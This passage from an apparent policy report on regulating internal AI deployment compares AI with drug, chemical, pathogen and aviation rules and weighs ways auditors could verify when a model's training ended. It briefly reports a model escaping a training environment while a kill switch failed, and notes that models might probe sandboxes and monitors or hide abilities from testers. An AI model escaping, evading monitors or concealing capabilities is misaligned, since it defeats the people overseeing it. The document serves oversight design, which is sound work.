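The US rules on chemicals offer a better template. A manufacturer may try a new substance on a limited market before full commercial production if it persuades the Environmental Protection Agency that doing so poses no unreasonable risk. Stix and colleagues note that the manufacturer's application must state the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of people it will supply, and the maximum number who may be exposed. A similar permission for AI could limit the number of staff and agents, the agents' computing power, and the systems the agents can reach.

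Drug regulators also have a sensible approach to products that differ from the version tested, a problem AI developers face when they test one snapshot of a model and use another. The FDA advises companies to describe any differences between the product they tested on animals and the one they plan to give people, and to discuss how those differences might affect safety. An AI developer could be required to give the same explanation whenever its staff get a different version from the one it tested.

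### Dangerous in storage

Stored model weights can be stolen, so they pose a risk even when not in use, unlike a grounded aircraft. Stix and colleagues therefore give aviation and nuclear power less attention than dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They reason that an aircraft crash or a test-reactor accident usually does local damage, whereas a pathogen or toxic chemical can spread quickly and widely and do harm that is hard to undo.

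Rules on pathogens are the strongest precedent for controlling a model that nobody is using. In the United States, a laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it may possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus, for any purpose. It must submit plans for physical security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. METR cites pathogen research and nuclear technology as fields where developers must have strong security long before deployment.

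This precedent, like the risk of theft, supports setting the trigger before training ends. But the timing is harder for AI than the precedent suggests. The government publishes a list of the agents it controls, so a laboratory knows what it will receive when it orders one. A developer has to test a checkpoint to find out what it can do, and by then it already has the weights.

These industries have no good counterpart to a model that helps build its successor. If the FDA stops a trial, the drug does no harm to people who have not taken it. But if a company withdraws a model that has already written training code or generated training data, some of the model's faults may remain in the next one. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason.

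Drug and AI companies also have different incentives to seek approval. A drug under investigation earns its maker almost nothing, so the FDA can demand extensive evidence in return for permission to sell. An AI company, however, may get some of its largest benefits from a model before selling it, by using it for research. A regulator that controlled only the sale would have much less influence over a company willing to delay selling.

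Under the drug rule, a company may not "unduly prolong" an investigation once its results seem good enough to support an application to sell the drug. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from keeping a model in its research stage for years to avoid stricter duties. But it should require the developer to move to the next set of safeguards, not to release the model, since some models may be too dangerous to release.

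### Failure rates

Regulators in older industries also know much better what to require. AI Futures Project cites an FAA limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Engineers estimate whether an aircraft meets this limit from failure data on individual parts and the backups in its design, because a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to test it directly.

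Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and can land with any one of them. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

The calculation only works if the engineers have good failure data and the systems really are independent. Suppose a single cause, such as a fire, also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of disabling all three. The total risk is then about 10,000 times the limit, however reliable each system is on its own.

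Both requirements are hard to meet for AI. Nobody has decades of data on how often sandboxes, monitors and shutdown systems fail against frontier models. The failures may not be independent, since a capable model trying to escape can look for weaknesses in all of them. In September 2026, a model escaped from OpenAI's training environment, and the kill switch failed in the same incident.

AI Futures Project gives a tentative example of a numerical limit for AI, an average risk of existential catastrophe of about 1 percent per month for each company. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, that is about 14,000 times the FAA's hourly figure, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The group calls its limit "enormously high" but thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet. It acknowledges that such risk assessments are subjective. It based the 1 percent on assumptions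 about three companies, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, rather than on a record of failures.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety practices in older industries developed gradually, as people learned from accidents. For example, the US Congress first required evidence of drug safety in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Stelling and colleagues argue that learning from accidents may not be good enough for AI, because some possible harms are irreversible or global. AI abilities can also improve suddenly, and models might hide them from testers.

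They also scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since. Low scores may also be natural in such a young field, as the paper acknowledges. Still, if companies haven't settled how much risk is acceptable, a regulator reviewing a model before internal use would have no agreed standard to apply.

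This is probably the best objection to copying these systems, but it is weaker against their early stages than their late ones. When the FDA allows a Phase 1 trial, nobody knows whether the drug works or exactly what it will do in people. The agency compensates by keeping the trial small and having researchers watch it closely. Similarly, an AI regulator that couldn't yet judge whether a model was safe enough for millions of customers could limit it to a few tasks in a monitored environment.

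### The price of an early gate

Early control also has critics in the older industries, including at the FDA. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, then acting director of the agency's centre for biological products, warned that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but only nine months in China. When trials move abroad, the FDA loses some of its ability to oversee their safety. People make a similar argument about AI rules that would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

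The 30-day review accounts for only about 4 percent of this two-year delay. Mikhail attributes more of it to uncertainty about how much evidence the FDA needs, because the existing guidance wasn't written specifically for Phase 1. Companies fear a clinical hold, so they send too much. Even after the FDA lets a trial proceed, ethics reviews, contracts and recruitment slow it down.

The FDA launched a pilot in September that keeps the 30-day review but lets its staff examine parts of an application as they become ready (FDA, 2026). A reviewer of AI models could similarly examine security plans and monitoring tools during training, leaving only the tests on the final weights until training ends.

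An end-of-training rule could create the problem Mikhail complained about if it required every release safeguard before staff could use a model. That would be a bit like requiring Phase 3 evidence before a Phase 1 trial. The company would lack the evidence that comes from supervised use, so it would either wait or submit many documents that didn't answer the reviewer's main questions.

Frequent updates would make the problem worse. In the invented example of a developer that has to reassess its model four times in 12 weeks, a separate 30-day review each time would add up to 120 days of review in 84 days. Drug companies amend their existing application rather than file a new one for every change in a trial programme. An AI developer could similarly keep one file for a line of models and explain what had changed, with a full review only for a large jump in capability or permissions.

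### One trigger or several

The precedents from these industries support using several triggers. The pathogen rules suggest securing the weights before the first dangerous checkpoint. The rules for drugs, aircraft and reactors suggest an outside check before a model gets access to real systems, followed by wider permissions as evidence accumulates. The full release standard would still apply at release. The end of training would be a good time to inspect the final weights, and a developer could be barred from putting them into use until that inspection was complete.

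Stix and colleagues reach a broadly similar view. They recommend that a team inside the company test each highly advanced model before internal use and report to a separate board, which would decide who may use the model and for what. They base these access limits partly on the caps for test-marketing chemicals, and their proposed disaster plans on the incident plans that pathogen laboratories must have. However, they address their recommendations to companies, whereas in every industry they studied a government agency sets or enforces the limits. They attribute this focus on companies to their report's narrow scope and leave open whether governments should step in later. One of their options, a board of outside experts, would be more independent than a company committee but would lack the FDA's power to stop a trial.

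The FDA's system also avoids one of the hardest problems with an end-of-training rule. Its 30 days run from the date the agency receives the application, which the agency confirms to the company in writing, so nobody has to establish when the chemists finished making the molecule. The waiting period annawang proposed works the same way, starting when a developer files a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor. A developer that filed late would only delay itself, as long as someone could detect unregistered use.

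## How outsiders could check when training ended

The end of a training run leaves no public trace, unlike a model's release. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, gives it to staff on 10 March and tells a regulator that training ended on 20 April. Under an end-of-training rule, the company has delayed its release safeguards by 50 days, and staff have used the model without them for 41. An outsider would need evidence that the company can't easily alter or withhold to show that the date is false.

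An honest company might also use a different event than outsiders do to mark the end of training, so a rule has to define that event before anyone can check the date.

### The regulator's circle

A regulator normally works out whether a law covers an activity, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and penalises it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper point out that this sequence fails for internal models. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as how much computing went into a model, what it can do and how staff use it. The regulator needs those facts to establish that the law applies, but can't compel the company to hand them over until it has done so.

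Under the proposed federal evaluation programme, for example, a company could breach its duty to take part by running a highly capable model internally for years. Outsiders wouldn't find out unless an employee came forward or the company eventually released the model.

Checking when training ended is hardest if regulators don't know the company exists. They already know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, but they may not know which models those companies have. Registration only identifies the developers. New York will require large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, but this won't tell the state which models they are running. California has no register.

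Notice of each large training run would help more. If a company gave notice in January of a ten-week run and had reported nothing further by June, the regulator would know to ask about that run. The notice wouldn't prove when the run ended, and a dishonest company could leave a run out. But a large run is hard to hide completely because it needs a large data centre. A regulator could require notice from anyone operating a data centre above a certain size, and it can check the size without knowing anything about the models inside.

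### Computing records

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, takes about 29 days to reach the $10^{26}$ operations at which the California and New York laws apply. Data centre records would show when a load that large started and stopped, so they are decent evidence of when pretraining ended.

They are much weaker evidence for the later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look from outside like staff using it. The last run may also be tiny. A day of training on 1,000 of those chips adds about 0.035 percent to the total, so an audit that measured total computing to within 1 percent could miss four weeks of such training. To find the last update to the weights, an auditor would need the training software's own logs, which the company controls.

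Kwon and Casper suggest avoiding the question by limiting how much computing a model may use while running before obligations begin. Under an invented limit of 10,000 chip-hours, a small test team using 50 chips would have a little over eight days, while a company running the model on 5,000 chips would reach the limit in two hours. Kwon and Casper consider such limits harder to game than definitions of "deployment", though the amount of computing may not track the risk well. The count would also have to carry over from one checkpoint to the next, or a company could reset it with a small update.

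### Checkpoint fingerprints

A developer could send an auditor the fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day the checkpoint was saved. This would give away very little, since nobody can work out the weights from a fingerprint. If the model the developer declared finished on 20 April matched a fingerprint filed on 1 March, the auditor would know that the developer had held those exact weights for 50 days.

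The company could get around this by making one trivial update in April, which would change the fingerprint. The auditor would then need to test both checkpoints. If they performed equally well on every test, the extra seven weeks of claimed training would look suspicious, although the company might have spent them fixing one rare fault.

A fingerprint also shows only that the model existed by the date the fingerprint was filed. If the company files nothing until 20 April, the auditor can't tell whether the weights are a day old or two months old. The model's knowledge cutoff gives the earliest date training could have ended, but this is a loose limit when the final stages of training add no recent text.

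Government testers could provide the same kind of independent evidence. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A tester who received a checkpoint on 15 March could later confirm that it existed by then. But officials wanted to understand models before their market release, so they might never receive a model that a company planned to keep for itself.

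### Access records

Records of who ran which checkpoint would show that staff began using the model on 10 March. For most of the risks, this date is more useful than the end of training, and it is easier to check because use leaves traces in several places. An auditor could compare the access records with the computing records and the history of changes to the company's code. The company would have to explain, for example, why 2,000 chips had spent a week running a model that supposedly had no users.

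The auditor wouldn't have to read everything. Suppose staff used an undeclared model on 20 days out of 90, and the auditor examined all activity on five days chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the 20 days is

$$1 - \frac{70 \times 69 \times 68 \times 67 \times 66}{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87 \times 86} \approx 0.72.$$

This only works if the records are complete. Anthropic's records had a gap even when the company was investigating its own incident, and a company with something to hide would presumably leave more gaps.

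### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

An outside auditor usually starts from what the company provides. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the reviewers had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That material is a good basis for judging whether the company's argument is sound, but it would reveal a false training date only if somebody asked about the date and the answer was inconsistent with the other documents.

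Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing when training ended because they work inside the company for longer. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to give such evaluators "employee-like access". An evaluator in the building on 1 March might hear engineers talking about the finished model, see it appear in the internal tools, and ask why no safeguards had come with it. The METR and Redwood team at OpenAI couldn't do this because it arrived after the incident.

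Even employee-like access may not show an evaluator when training ended, because companies restrict their most sensitive projects to small groups and many employees don't know either. An evaluator would need an explicit right to see the list of checkpoints and the training logs. The arrangement would also be stronger if the company couldn't revoke access in response to an embarrassing report.

Some engineers will always know when training really ended. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But Kwon and Casper note that the law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may not include the engineer who started the last training run. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent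 protections. A law meant to expose false dates should protect anyone who reports one, including contractors.

### Penalties for a false date

SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that a statement about when a training run ended isn't a statement about risk. A rule that depended on the end date would work better if it required a signed declaration of that date and penalised false declarations.

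The penalty also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If using a model early is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of getting caught is 72 percent, the fine has to exceed about $69 million. If the chance is 10 percent, it has to exceed $500 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company it classes as a large developer.

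Kwon and Casper list stronger options: fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do or how the company uses them. Personal liability seems especially suited to a signed end-of-training date, since an executive can't easily blame a false date on a difficult technical judgement. They add that none of these measures works unless violations are detected, so the information problem remains and whistleblowers are essential.

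### What developers would disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about their internal models, and discuss how the answers could cause harm. The table gives some examples.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, and what share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn of a new training run early, or speed up their own research in response | Tell auditors first and publish after a short delay, or publish only rough figures |
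| Use | How long models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews | Competitors learn how the company works, and heavy automation attracts criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted third parties |
| Safeguards | Which monitoring and controls are in place, and how the company has tried to defeat them | Attackers or a misaligned model learn where the weaknesses are | Send details through secure channels and redact the public version |
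| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and which uses the company forbids | Weak internal processes become public | Let outsiders review them confidentially |

They prefer regular standalone reports to extra pages in a system card, because a system card appears only when a company releases a model. They acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because people can later check a company's claims against its published safety framework. This is not very reassuring for a training date, because the framework helps only if contrary evidence eventually comes out, which may not happen if the model never leaves the company.

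The IAPS guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues recommends a fuller argument, in which a developer would assess whether misbehaving models and malicious insiders each have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The developer would also give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. When companies decide what to redact, the guide advises them to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the published report.

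Neither proposal would have companies report the date training ended. The IAPS reports follow internal deployment and changes in risk. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but ranked that question below ones about the model's tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That order is sensible for judging how dangerous a model is, but for enforcing a trigger point, the duration of use is one of the most useful facts a company could disclose, and it should be among the safest to disclose. If a company reported on 31 March that a model had been in use for 40 days, a regulator could work out that use began on about 19 February, and a competitor would learn nothing about how the model works.

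### Evaluators and auditors in late 2026

Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by November 2026. Amodei also wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

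The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. A month later, by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

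None of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, refers to the date training ended. An auditor could still examine the safeguards in place on that date, because the first layer covers both training and deployment. But a finished, undeployed model is arguably in neither stage. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which they could do without learning when a model was finished.

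Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators likewise covers access but not the recording of any particular date. The company's 14-day waiting period runs from the end of training, so outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic has kept to it unless they know when training ended. An embedded evaluator could supply this evidence with little effort. On the day the developer froze the final checkpoint, the evaluator would record the checkpoint's fingerprint and list which safeguards were switched on. The external auditor could later compare that record with the access logs.
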